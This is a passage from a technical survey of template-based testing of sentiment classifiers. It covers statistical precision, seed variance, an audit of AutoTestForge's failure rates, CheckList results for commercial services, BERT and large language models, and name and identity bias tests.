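With ρ at 0.8, the test set carries about as much information as 12 or 13 independent cases, and the margin of error around a 40% failure rate grows from 1.4 to about 27 percentage points. The value 0.8 is only an illustration, but testers can estimate ρ from their own results. With many cases per template, ρ is roughly the variance of the templates' failure rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. If a model fails 90% of the cases in five templates and 10% in the other five, the variance is 0.16, p is 0.5, and ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

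By the same formula, when ρ is 0.8, ten templates have an effective size of at most 10/0.8 = 12.5, however many words fill their slots. Adding templates would improve the suite by raising that limit.

| Templates | Cases per template | Total cases | Effective size at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 124 |

The 5,000 cases give a precise result for the ten templates themselves. The wide margin applies to conclusions about a capability, such as handling negation in general, because the ten templates are a small sample of those that people could have written. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, the same model's failure rate on negation depended heavily on who had written the templates.

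Even the corrected margin may be too narrow, since several templates often come from one description of a sentence structure and resemble each other. A report on a suite should therefore give the failure rate for each template and the number of templates and structures. To compare two models on the same suite, a tester can count the templates on which each does better. If the models were equally good and the templates independent, one model or the other would do better on at least nine of ten templates only about 2% of the time.

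### Models that differ only in their random seed

A failure rate also depends on random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on the SST-2 film reviews ten times, changing only the seed. They then ran 18 tests, most adapted from CheckList.

One model was an outlier, with 90.8% accuracy on the validation data, and the researchers excluded it from the main analysis. The other nine scored between 94.2% and 95.1%, so they were almost interchangeable by the usual standard. None of the nine made an error on the easiest tests, 1,350 plain sentences such as "I despise that director".

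The failure rates differed most on negated praise with neutral words in the middle, as in the sentence about Brazil. Three of the nine models handled both this structure and simple negation better than the rest. A developer who trained only one model could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about how well ALBERT handles negation, depending on the seed.

Models with similar failure rates often failed on different sentences. The researchers measured the overlap with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the models fail on the same cases and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.11 for negated praise with neutral words in the middle, 0.03 for simple negation, and 0.25 for sentences about something that used to be true and no longer is, such as a changed opinion of a film.

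Agreement was highest, at 0.58, on a test of what suits a film genre. In its labels, "terrifying" is praise for a horror film and "calming" is criticism, and all nine models got such sentences wrong. Agreement was also fairly high, at 0.48, on one of the excluded tests with unreliable labels, though that figure covers only the first five models. If separately trained models all miss the same expected answer, they may share a weakness or the answer may be wrong, so these cases are a good place to start checking labels.

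The researchers averaged each model's weights over several points in training, hoping to make the models more alike. This lowered most failure rates slightly, but two models became worse at negation. With the first four normal seeds, averaging seemed to raise agreement on the validation data from 0.23 to 0.36, but with all nine, agreement rose only from 0.39 to 0.41.

Most of the published failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa come from a single trained copy of each model. These rates describe that copy, which is what a company needs to know before releasing it. A researcher comparing two designs or training methods should train several copies of each and report the range of failure rates.

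### Why failure rates on two suites are not comparable

A suite with a 30% failure rate may not find more bugs than one with a 15% rate. Yang and colleagues point out that the suite with the lower rate may contain more failures in total. A suite of 100 cases with a failure rate of 50% produces 50 failures, while a suite of 10,000 cases with a rate of 10% produces 1,000. A higher total doesn't necessarily mean more bugs either, because all 1,000 failures could come from one template. A suite can also have a high rate because its labels are wrong or because someone has removed the easy cases.

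They propose measuring how much a model learns from each suite instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Combine the suites and draw a common test set at random.
2. Remove the test cases from each suite and use the rest as training data.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each suite's training data.
4. Run every copy on the common test set.

The **patched failure rate** of suite k is the share of the common test set that the copy trained on suite k gets wrong:

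patched failure rate = (number of i with M_k(x_i) ≠ y_i) / N

Here M_k is that copy, x_i is a test case, y_i is its label, and N is the number of test cases. A lower rate is better because it means the suite's examples corrected more of the model's errors.

Yang and colleagues used this measure to compare CheckList with TestAug, their method of adding cases written by GPT-3. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five random splits.

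| Task and model | Before training | After CheckList | After TestAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, ALBERT | 32.6% | 13.4 ± 6.5% | 11.3 ± 10.0% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 33.9% | 9.0 ± 4.2% | 8.3 ± 4.2% |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 29.5% | 6.5 ± 3.4% | 3.9 ± 2.1% |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 14.2% | 3.7 ± 2.3% | 1.6 ± 1.0% |
| Question pairs, ALBERT | 38.1% | 7.1 ± 0.8% | 0.6 ± 0.4% |
| Question pairs, BERT | 36.0% | 6.2 ± 1.5% | 0.5 ± 0.4% |
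| Question pairs, DistilBERT | 49.8% | 12.5 ± 16.4% | 1.1 ± 2.4% |

TestAug has the lower average in every row. For ALBERT and BERT on question pairs, the difference is large compared with the variation between splits. For sentiment, the difference is small, and with only five splits the ALBERT and BERT results could easily be due to chance.

The measure is fairer than comparing raw failure rates, but it is still biased. The common test set contains cases from both suites, so a model trained on GPT-3's sentences has an advantage on the part of the test that GPT-3 wrote. Because the split is random, cases from one template can also end up in both the training data and the test set, so a model can pass by learning the template rather than the capability. Holding out whole templates, or using a third suite as the test set, would avoid this. The measure also doesn't detect wrong labels, because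 a model that has learned a suite's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. The method also requires a model that the tester can fine-tune, which rules out many commercial services.

### An audit of AutoTestForge's failure rates

AutoTestForge has a language model write templates, then expands the filled cases. Its headline failure rates are 30.89% for sentiment and 34.58% for similarity. Xing and colleagues compare these with CheckList's 15.97% and 17.83% and conclude that their method detects more errors. Several causes of the difference are unrelated to the quality of the tests.

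The final filter is the most important. Five classifiers vote on each case, and the program keeps the case only if at least one vote differs from the expected label. At least one in five votes on every case in the final suite is therefore a failure, so the classifiers' mean failure rate must be at least 20%, whatever sentences the program started with.

The same filter would make an ordinary dataset look like a powerful test. The BERT sentiment classifier fails 6.7% of the SST-2 test sentences. Suppose all five voters get the same 80% of the test sentences right, and the filter removes those sentences. BERT is one of the voters, so all its failures remain, and its failure rate rises fivefold to 6.7/20 = 33.5%.

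Two of the four models tested in each task are voters. The filter keeps every case that a voter fails, but it drops a case that a non-voting model fails if all five voters pass it. The table shows the failure rates on human-written templates before and after expansion and filtering.

| Task and model | Voter? | Plain templates | Final suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | No | 28.72% | 33.91% |
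| Sentiment, ALBERT | No | 17.02% | 34.17% |
| Sentiment, BERT | Yes | 13.29% | 31.08% |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | Yes | 4.83% | 29.30% |
| Similarity, ALBERT | No | 32.58% | 35.39% |
| Similarity, BERT | No | 25.86% | 39.23% |
| Similarity, RoBERTa | Yes | 8.75% | 33.66% |
| Similarity, XLNet | Yes | 4.14% | 39.01% |

The voters' failure rates rose the most in both tasks. This doesn't prove that voting caused the rise, because the voters started with the lowest rates and had the most room to get worse. But the final suite is clearly worse for telling models apart. The best and worst similarity models are 28 points apart on the plain templates. In the final suite, the gap is less than 6 points, and the model that had been best is almost level with the worst.

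The filter can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose the program has 1,000 altered cases, of which 50 have the wrong label. If all five voters agree with the label on 750 of the correctly labeled cases, the filter removes those 750. A case with a wrong label stays if at least one voter labels it correctly. If all 50 stay, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 20%. Wrong labels are likely in AutoTestForge because one of its three attacks changed "powerful" to "terrible" in the study by Huang and colleagues. Xing and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

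An earlier round of voting is meant to catch label errors. If most of the voting classifiers predict a different label from the one a case was given, the case goes to GPT-3.5 for rewriting. But the majority can be wrong. Four of the five models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested failed most sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", so a vote among those five would usually have rejected the right label. In the similarity task, three of the five classifiers were trained on news sentences or graded similarity scores rather than Quora questions, so they may reject a label only because they use a looser definition of "same".

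Selection also raises the headline rates, because for each tested model Xing and colleagues used the highest failure rate from their three template-writing models. For sentiment templates based on human descriptions, the figures for DistilBERT, ALBERT and BERT come from GPT-4's templates, while RoBERTa's comes from Claude's. Averaging the rates across the three template-writing models instead lowers both headline rates by almost three percentage points.

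Selection has a larger effect on the claim that machines write better templates than people. One row of results for plain machine-written sentiment templates is also a copying error that exactly repeats a set of results for expanded templates. Calculated the same way as in the other rows, its average should be 27.95% rather than 29.03%.

| | Published rate | Average over three template writers |
|---|---|---|
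| Headline, sentiment | 30.89% | 28.0% |
| Headline, similarity | 34.58% | 31.8% |
| Plain templates, machine descriptions, sentiment | 29.03% | 18.3% |
| Plain templates, machine descriptions, similarity | 26.64% | 18.6% |
| Plain templates, human descriptions, sentiment | 22.06% | 15.8% |
| Plain templates, human descriptions, similarity | 25.00% | 20.8% |

The corresponding rates for templates written entirely by people are 15.97% and 17.83%. The published advantage of machine-written templates therefore shrinks from up to 13 points to at most 3, and it disappears in one comparison.

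A failure rate can be imprecise even when it is based on many cases. AutoTestForge's 36 templates, with 500 cases each, produce 18,000 cases before expansion. If the correlation within templates is 0.8, those cases are only as informative as about 45 independent ones. Chance could easily produce a 3-point difference between two such suites.

Expansion also makes the text worse. NVIDIA's classifier rated under 3% of sentences as low quality before expansion and more than 30% after. The classifier is imprecise on single sentences, since its developers trained it on samples of web text and it matched their ratings 82.5% of the time, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. In a breakdown for DistilBERT, the attacked cases, which a program had altered specifically to cause errors, also had by far the highest failure rates, usually above 50%. Some of the headline rate therefore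 comes from these cases.

The sentiment prompt for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o gives contradictory instructions, which may have caused some failures. It asks whether a text is positive or negative, then offers the labels "positive-1" and "neutral-0", and finally asks for "negative-0" or "positive-1". The published similarity averages for each way of writing templates also leave out one of the four models, Llama 3 8B. Including it raises the failure rate on expanded human-written templates from 26.88% to 34.5%.

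Some findings still hold. Before expansion, templates written by language models exposed errors at about the same rate as those written by people, so a tester can save time by having a model write them, without an obvious loss, as long as someone checks the labels. RoBERTa had the lowest average failure rate of the four sentiment models both on CheckList's templates and in the final suites. The expanded cases probably also reveal many genuine errors, but the number is unknown. A tester using them should calculate the failure rate before the final vote, report the attacked cases separately, and read a sample of the failures from each group.

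## What template tests found in sentiment models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first broad set of template tests on sentiment models. They tested the November 2019 versions of three commercial services and two classifiers trained on film reviews. The services gave similar results in April 2020. The figures are too old to guide a choice between the services, but later models make several of the same errors.

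### Five classifiers in 2019

The table shows failure rates in percent, leaving out the tests that swap names and places.

| Capability | Test | Right answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Plain fact: "The company is Australian" | Neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Vocabulary | Plain opinion: "I despised that aircraft" | The opinion stated | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
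| Vocabulary | Compliment added to a tweet | Not more negative | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Vocabulary | Insult added to a tweet | Not more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Robustness | Web address or user name added | Unchanged | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Robustness | Two neighbouring letters swapped | Unchanged | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Temporal order | Opinion that has changed | Present opinion | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
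| Negation | "The food is not poor" | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation | "This aircraft is not private" | Neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation | Negation at the end: "… but it wasn't" | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation | Negated praise, neutral words in between | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
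| Semantic roles | Author disagrees with other people | Author's opinion | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Semantic roles | Question answered "Yes" | Opinion in the question | 9.0 | 57.6 | 20.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Semantic roles | Question answered "No" | Opinion reversed | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

BERT and RoBERTa failed 80% or more of the tests in the two rows that accept only "neutral", mostly because they have no neutral label. The services do have one, so comparing their results in the two rows is useful. Microsoft's service failed none of the plain facts but 40.4% of the negated ones, and Amazon's failure rate rose from 4.8% to 74.2%. "This aircraft is not private" is no more of an opinion than "That is a private aircraft", but the services probably treated "not" itself as a sign of dissatisfaction, perhaps because it is common in complaints.

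The lack of a neutral label can't explain the failures on negation at the end of a sentence. Those sentences accept both "positive" and "neutral", so only "negative" counts as a failure. Microsoft's and Amazon's services must therefore have labelled all of them negative. To get "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" right, a model has to connect the last word with "awful". The services behaved as if "awful" alone determined the sentiment. RoBERTa's 7.2% failure rate shows that a fairly small model can learn the construction from film reviews. Its lead over BERT is probably not due to chance in one training run, because Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between separately trained copies, with RoBERTa failing 21% of CheckList's cases and BERT failing 88%.

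Neutral words between a negation and the praise it cancels also caused many failures. Google's service failed 76.4% of the time on sentences from a simple template, such as "I didn't love the food". It failed every time on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". This suggests that the models apply a negation mainly to words close to it. However, only "negative" counts as correct in this test, and a reader could defend "neutral" for some of these sentences, so the services' failure rates of nearly 100% may include some reasonable answers. BERT seldom gives the middling probabilities that count as neutral, so most of its 74.0% failure rate probably comes from sentences it labelled positive.

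Other tests put two opposing opinions in one sentence. A model that picked one at random would fail half the cases, and a model that answered "neutral" would fail them all. Amazon's extra label, "mixed", is a natural answer to such a sentence but not the expected one. When the opinions differed in time, the services failed 37% to 42% of cases, not much better than guessing. When the opinions belonged to different people, all five classifiers did worse. In the examples that Ribeiro and colleagues print for both tests, the opinion that counts comes last, so a model could pass those by favouring the end of the sentence. The gap between the tests suggests that "used to" and "now" helped the models more than "some people" and "I" did.

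On the question tests, a model that looked only at the adjective would pass every "Yes" case and fail every "No" case, so its two failure rates would add up to 100%. Microsoft's add up to 106% and Amazon's to 102%, close to that pattern. Google's add up to 148%, perhaps because its service often returned "neutral". BERT's and RoBERTa's add up to less than 60%, so the answer to the question did affect their labels. They may still have treated "No" as just another negative word. A model that did this would get "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." right and "Do I think this company is bad? No." wrong. With equal numbers of each, it would fail half of the "No" cases, close to the 55% that both models failed.

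Adding a random web address or user name to a tweet changed the label from each of the five classifiers more often than adding a typo did. The added addresses and names changed the label from Amazon's service on about a quarter of the tweets. The models seem to give some weight to all text, even text that expresses no opinion.

Google's 34.6% failure rate on added insults may arise because the service scores each sentence and averages the results. A mild insult added to a furious tweet would then raise the average, and a mild compliment added to an enthusiastic tweet would lower it. BERT's failure rates of almost zero on these two tests are less impressive than they look because its probabilities are so extreme.

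BERT and RoBERTa did better than the services on almost every test, except those that require a neutral answer. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising, because the companies advertised their services for social media and improved them with customer feedback, while the two research models had learned only from film reviews. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the services, because they can fail by answering "neutral" when the right answer is "positive" or "negative", while a two-label classifier rarely gives a neutral answer. But RoBERTa also led by a wide margin on "The food is not poor" and on negation at the end, where neutral answers pass.

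### Negation in real reviews

The same BERT and RoBERTa classifiers correctly labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of the negated reviews in the SST-2 validation set. That is only about one point below their accuracy on film reviews in general, so negation in real reviews seems to cause few extra errors. The two models differ by only 2.4 points on the negated reviews, compared with almost 78 points on the template test with negation at the end.

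Both results can be true if the difficult constructions are rare in reviews. BERT mislabelled 8.5% of the negated reviews. Suppose it fails 84.8% of reviews with the negation at the end, as it does in the template test. Even if those reviews caused all its errors, they could make up at most

8.5 / 84.8 ≈ 10%

of the negated reviews. Negated reviews are about 18% of the validation set, so the construction could occur in at most 1.8% of all reviews. The true share is probably much lower, since BERT must make other errors too. If other words in the reviews give the verdict away, though, the construction could be more common than this.

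BERT's accuracy on negated reviews is a fair estimate of how often it will go wrong on similar text by film critics, but a poor guide to text by people who write differently. Airline passengers, for example, might well describe a flight they had dreaded more often than critics describe a film that way. If 5% of an airline's messages had this form, a classifier that failed on 85% of them would mislabel more than 4% of all messages for this reason alone. The template test measures the failure rate, but finding out how common the form is requires counting real messages.

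### Revisions, double negatives and set phrases

Zhao and colleagues tested two classifiers, the large RoBERTa model trained on 15 datasets and a DistilBERT model trained on SST-2. The two had similar accuracy on the SST-2 validation data, at 92.4% and 91.0%. The table shows their failure rates on the templates, calculated from the published accuracies and rounded to whole percentages. Each template has a favourable and an unfavourable version.

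| Sentence | Favourable version | DistilBERT | RoBERTa-large | Unfavourable version | DistilBERT | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not … | awful | 0 | 0 | nice | 0 | 1 |
| I don't think this book is … | awful | 53 | 29 | nice | 1 | 0 |
| I can't find anything … to say about this book | awful | 94 | 9 | nice | 11 | 1 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't … | nice | 100 | 23 | awful | 65 | 2 |
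| … none will be as … as this book | nice | 99 | 0 | awful | 1 | 0 |
| I thought this book was …. I was wrong. | awful | 97 | 90 | nice | 55 | 43 |
| I was wrong. I thought this book was …. | awful | 100 | 99 | nice | 94 | 89 |

Both models handled a "not" directly before the adjective. On the harder sentences, they misclassified the favourable version more often than the unfavourable one, except where RoBERTa-large made no errors. Negations seem to push the answer towards "negative" even when they cancel a criticism, much as "not" did when the services classified plain facts.

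DistilBERT labelled nearly all the sentences with "I can't find anything" and "none will be as" negative, whichever adjective they contained, so its results for each pair add up to about 100%. Similarly, it failed every sentence of another comparative form, "There can't be any better book than this one". RoBERTa-large made almost no errors on the comparatives.

On double negatives, DistilBERT labelled every version of "It isn't true that this book isn't nice" as negative and about two thirds of the "awful" versions as positive. These failure rates add up to 165%, too high for a model that merely ignores the adjective. The labels would be right if the sentences began at "this book isn't", so DistilBERT apparently applied the inner negation but not the outer one. RoBERTa-large got most double negatives right but failed 23% of the favourable ones.

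Neither model handled "I was wrong" well. When the phrase came first, both labelled almost every sentence according to the adjective alone. When it came last, they did better if the revision was from praise to criticism. For that direction, Zhao and colleagues' table shows accuracies of 44.84% for DistilBERT and 57.29% for RoBERTa-large, close to what guessing would achieve, though they call both models "highly accurate".

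They attribute the difference between the two directions to the habits of film critics, but the word "wrong" offers a simpler explanation. It usually has a negative meaning, so a model that adds it to the other evidence will move towards "negative" whichever way the opinion is revised, which is correct after "nice" but not after "awful". A tester could separate the explanations by using a revision with no negative word, such as "I have changed my mind". The published counts imply that the template used nine revision phrases, but the table gives only one accuracy for all of them. RoBERTa-large's 10% on revised criticism could mean that it classified sentences correctly with only one of the nine phrases.

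RoBERTa-large's accuracy by adjective supports the idea that the model weighs words against one another. Accuracy was 70% on sentences with "appealing" but only 29% on those with "outstanding". For the negative adjectives "boring" and "pathetic", it was 30% and 11%. Accuracy was generally lower for stronger adjectives. A reader understands "I thought this book was outstanding. I was wrong." as easily as the same sentences with "appealing", but if the model is balancing evidence, a stronger adjective is harder to outweigh.

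Some failures involved particular phrases. DistilBERT labelled every sentence of the form "I was blown away by this book" as negative, while RoBERTa-large got 98.8% right. Only the noun varies in this template, so DistilBERT's 100% failure rate shows that it misunderstood one idiom. Both models failed every sentence that called something "a perfect little atrocity", presumably because of "perfect". Testing related phrases, such as "knocked out by" or "a perfect disaster", would help show whether a model is poor at idioms in general.

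### More varied sentences

ALiCT builds its cases from real film reviews, so comparing its results with CheckList's can test whether these weaknesses depend on CheckList's simple wording. Lee and colleagues ran both suites on the same three classifiers, all trained on SST-2. The table gives failure rates, with CheckList's first and ALiCT's second.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
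| Short sentences with an opinion | 0.30% / 5.92% | 1.61% / 9.24% | 1.44% / 4.27% |
| Opinion that has changed | 21.00% / 23.74% | 10.36% / 49.79% | 31.65% / 62.86% |
| Negated criticism | 11.77% / 91.75% | 3.21% / 87.37% | 10.82% / 86.67% |
| Negated praise, neutral words in between | 86.00% / 91.03% | 41.60% / 73.66% | 86.50% / 84.02% |
| Question answered "No" | 53.06% / 75.75% | 59.86% / 85.26% | 84.25% / 95.05% |

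The results for negated criticism look alarming but are the least reliable. ALiCT creates these cases by taking an unfavourable review sentence containing a phrase such as "This is" and changing "is" to "is not". It then expects a positive or neutral label. But a review sentence often contains more than one criticism, and negating one leaves the others unchanged. The cases also all come from only 67 original sentences.

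The cases about changed opinions have a similar problem. One begins "I used to disagree with saying that", quotes a critic's "This is junk food cinema at its greasiest", and ends "although now I like it". The expected label is "positive", but the sentence contradicts itself, because someone who used to disagree with that criticism presumably liked the film already. Such sentences may explain much of RoBERTa's rise from 10% to 50% on this test.

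The question test is more convincing. Its sentences are clumsy, but "No" after a question about a favourable review clearly rejects the praise. All three classifiers failed more often with review sentences than with CheckList's. A full review sentence usually contains more evidence of an opinion than one adjective, so a single "No" may have had less effect on the result. Even the plain sentences caused more errors, although ALiCT took them from the collection the classifiers were trained on.

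The best evidence in the study comes from pairs in which a classifier got the original sentence right but a longer version wrong. The longer version only adds one or more words meant to be neutral, so a doubtful label matters less. In the test of changed opinions, each classifier made this error on about 3% of the expanded sentences.

One such failure followed the addition of "literally" before "junk food cinema". To see why, Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words that would reproduce a prediction:

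1. They estimate how much each word contributes to the label.
2. They hide the whole sentence and reveal the word with the largest contribution.
3. They fill the hidden positions with random words to make 1,000 sentences, and count how many receive the original label.
4. If too few do, they reveal the next word and try again.

Before "literally" was added, the words needed for the prediction included "used to", "disagree with" and "I like it". Afterwards they included "This is literally junk food cinema", and "I like it" no longer mattered. "Literally" had little influence itself but changed the influence of the other words. In the "always beyond enthralling" example, "beyond" alone was enough to produce the wrong label in more than 90% of the random sentences. Neither case fits a model that follows the grammar of the sentence, and the "literally" case also shows the models do more than add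 up fixed scores for words.

### Results for large language models

Some general-purpose language models did much better on simple templates. Xing and colleagues tested four such models on human-written sentiment templates that had not yet been expanded. GPT-3.5 failed 1.87% of the cases, GPT-4o 2.16%, Llama 3 70B 17.97% and Llama 3 8B 18.68%. On the same templates, RoBERTa, the best of the fine-tuned classifiers, failed 4.83%, and ALBERT, one of the smallest, failed 17.02%.

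Llama 3 70B's result probably doesn't reflect a general weakness, because the model failed only about 4.4% of the cases from templates written by language models. The human-written set covers 12 sentence structures, so a model that failed every case from two of them and passed the rest would have a failure rate of 17%. The contradictory labels in the prompt could also have affected the models differently.

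The low rate for GPT-3.5 conflicts with the results of Lee and colleagues, who tested it on a sample of 368 CheckList cases for each capability. It failed only 3.26% of sentences with the negation at the end, which the commercial services did badly on in 2019. But it failed 39.13% of sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise, 49.18% of those where an opinion changed, 60.05% of those where the author disagreed with others, and 61.96% of questions answered "No". It even failed 53.80% of questions answered "Yes", while BERT failed 3.31%.

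A model that can interpret "but it wasn't" can probably interpret "Yes", so GPT-3.5 may have answered "neutral" to many of these sentences, which would pass the test of negation at the end and fail the others. That wouldn't explain why it also failed 64.13% of negated facts, where "neutral" is the right answer. Xing and colleagues used a different prompt and only two labels, and they had already filtered their human-written templates by a vote among smaller classifiers. The two figures for GPT-3.5 come from different tasks, and neither is a reliable estimate of how often it misclassifies sentiment.

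Expanding the human-written templates raised GPT-3.5's failure rate to 30.45% and GPT-4o's to 37.38%. The expanded cases include attacks and doubtful labels, so it is unclear how much worse the models performed.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares a model's answers on related texts, so it needs no labels. The researchers searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations that should hold between such answers, 32 of them for sentiment. They implemented 36 relations across four tasks and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. For sentiment, they drew 1,000 sentences from SST-2 and asked each model for a numerical score. Ordinary programs made the simple changes to the sentences, such as typos, and Hermes 2 made the more complex ones, such as paraphrases.

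The models broke the expected relation in 25% of the 75,424 sentiment tests. Three relations applied only to sentiment, and each involved a change that should make an opinion stronger. The models failed 13% of the tests that changed full stops to exclamation marks, 14% of those that added emphatic adverbs, and 21% of those that put nouns and adjectives in capitals. The researchers single out the capitals test as one that produced many failures and few false alarms. Some failures may still come from the scale, since a score already at its maximum can't rise.

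Because SST-2 has labels, the researchers could also check the models' answers to the original sentences. In 22% of the sentiment tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so the comparison revealed an error that checking the original answer against its label would have missed. In another 13%, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, so the comparison missed the error. Overall, the original answers were wrong in about 18% of the tests, more than double the error rate of the 2019 BERT classifier on film reviews. This suggests that asking for a numerical score and converting it to a label caused some of the errors.

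Many of the reported violations were false alarms. The researchers read 967 of them, spread evenly over the models, tasks and relations, and judged 62% to be real errors. If that share applied to sentiment, the 25% failure rate would fall to roughly 15%. The real share for sentiment may be higher, because numerical scores are easier to compare than free text. The most common cause was a change that altered the text too much or too little for the expected relation to hold. A typo generator, for example, turned "capital" into "apitpul". Synonyms cause a problem specific to sentiment. Replacing "great" with "superb" is supposed to leave the score unchanged, but a model that raises it may be right.

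Language models can also give different answers to the same input. The researchers ran all 99,099 failed tests from the four tasks nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in half or fewer. A tester who runs each case once will therefore report some failures that rarely recur and miss others that did not occur in that run. Repeating every case a few times, including those that passed, gives a better estimate of how often a user would see each error.

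All the general-purpose models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates can't be assumed to apply to 2026 models. CheckList's sentences are public and easy to rerun, but the conflicting results for GPT-3.5 show how much the results depend on the prompt. Anyone testing a newer model should use a fixed list of allowed labels, say in the prompt when "neutral" is a valid answer, and count neutral answers separately from reversed ones.

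## Swapping names and identity words in sentiment tests

A sentiment classifier should give "The conversation with Ebony was great" the same score as "The conversation with Amanda was great". Testers check this by changing only a name or a word for a nationality, religion or other group in a sentence and comparing the scores.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose sentence i has two versions, aᵢ and bᵢ, that mention members of groups A and B, and f is the classifier's score. Over n sentences,

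mean gap = (1/n) Σ [f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)].

The other common measure is the share of pairs in which the label changes. Here is an invented example for a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 and labels anything above 0.5 as positive:

| Sentence | Group A | Group B | Gap | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation with … was great. | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 | No |
| I saw … in the market. | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | Yes |
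| … feels angry. | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | No |

The mean gap is 0.05, and one label in three changes. The label changes only where the score was already near the threshold, and CheckList's invariance rule would pass even that case because the score moved by less than 0.1. A mean gap can also mislead because opposite gaps cancel out. If group A scores 0.30 higher in one sentence and group B scores 0.30 higher in another, the mean is zero.

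Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, measured how much sentiment scores vary across names. On a scale from −1 to +1, the model they tested gave "I hate Katy Perry" −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60. Both scores are negative, so comparing only labels would miss the 0.50 gap. They also point out that a name can rightly affect the score, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not score the same.

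### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known set of such sentences comes from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). It uses 11 short templates, of which seven contain an emotion word, as in "The situation makes {person} feel {emotion}", and four are neutral, as in "{person} has two children".

The person slot has 60 entries. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of female or male and African American or European American. The other 20 are matched phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Each emotion slot has 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The corpus therefore has 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

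Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the test as part of a 2018 competition in which systems scored tweets from 0 to 1 for the strength of an emotion or for how positive they were. Entrants also had to score a second set of sentences "of unknown origin" and learned its purpose only afterwards. Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions. For each submission, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 pairs for race. Each race pair matched the average score for the African American names with the average for the European American names. The table shows how many submissions had a statistically significant gap in each direction.

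| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gap | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The race results closely follow a stereotype, with more anger, fear and sadness for African American names and more joy for European American ones. But among submissions with a significant gap, the average difference was small, at most 0.03 and usually about 0.01 for race. The largest difference on any single gender pair was 0.34.

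A significant gap here is a consistent one, not necessarily a large one. On the four emotion scores, submissions with no significant gender gap had differences of about 0.04 in each direction, which cancelled out but were roughly twice those of the submissions with a significant gap. Most of these submissions also did poorly on the ordinary tweets, so choosing one of them as the fair option would be a mistake.

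The race figures also depend on a short list of names. If a system scored one of the 20 African American names 0.2 too low, the group's average would fall by 0.01, about the size of the typical gap, in all 144 comparisons. A tester should check the results for each name before concluding that a system disfavours the group. Agreement between submissions is better evidence than any one significant result, although many teams used the same word lists and pretrained components.

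Those shared components may cause much of the race gap. In a simple baseline trained only on the competition's tweets, race differences varied by less than 0.002 from pair to pair, compared with up to 0.15 in other submissions. The baseline's gender differences varied by 0.09 to 0.2, so the tweets probably contributed to the gender gap.

### Names, places and groups in CheckList

CheckList swaps names and places in real tweets to airlines. Its test that replaces neutral words is a useful comparison. The table gives failure rates in percent.

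| Word replaced | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

For all five models, changing a person's name caused fewer failures than changing a neutral word. Changing a place name caused more failures only for Google's and Amazon's models. Most of the name failures may therefore come from general instability rather than anything the models learned about particular people or places. The tests also don't sort the names into groups, so a high failure rate doesn't show who is at a disadvantage.

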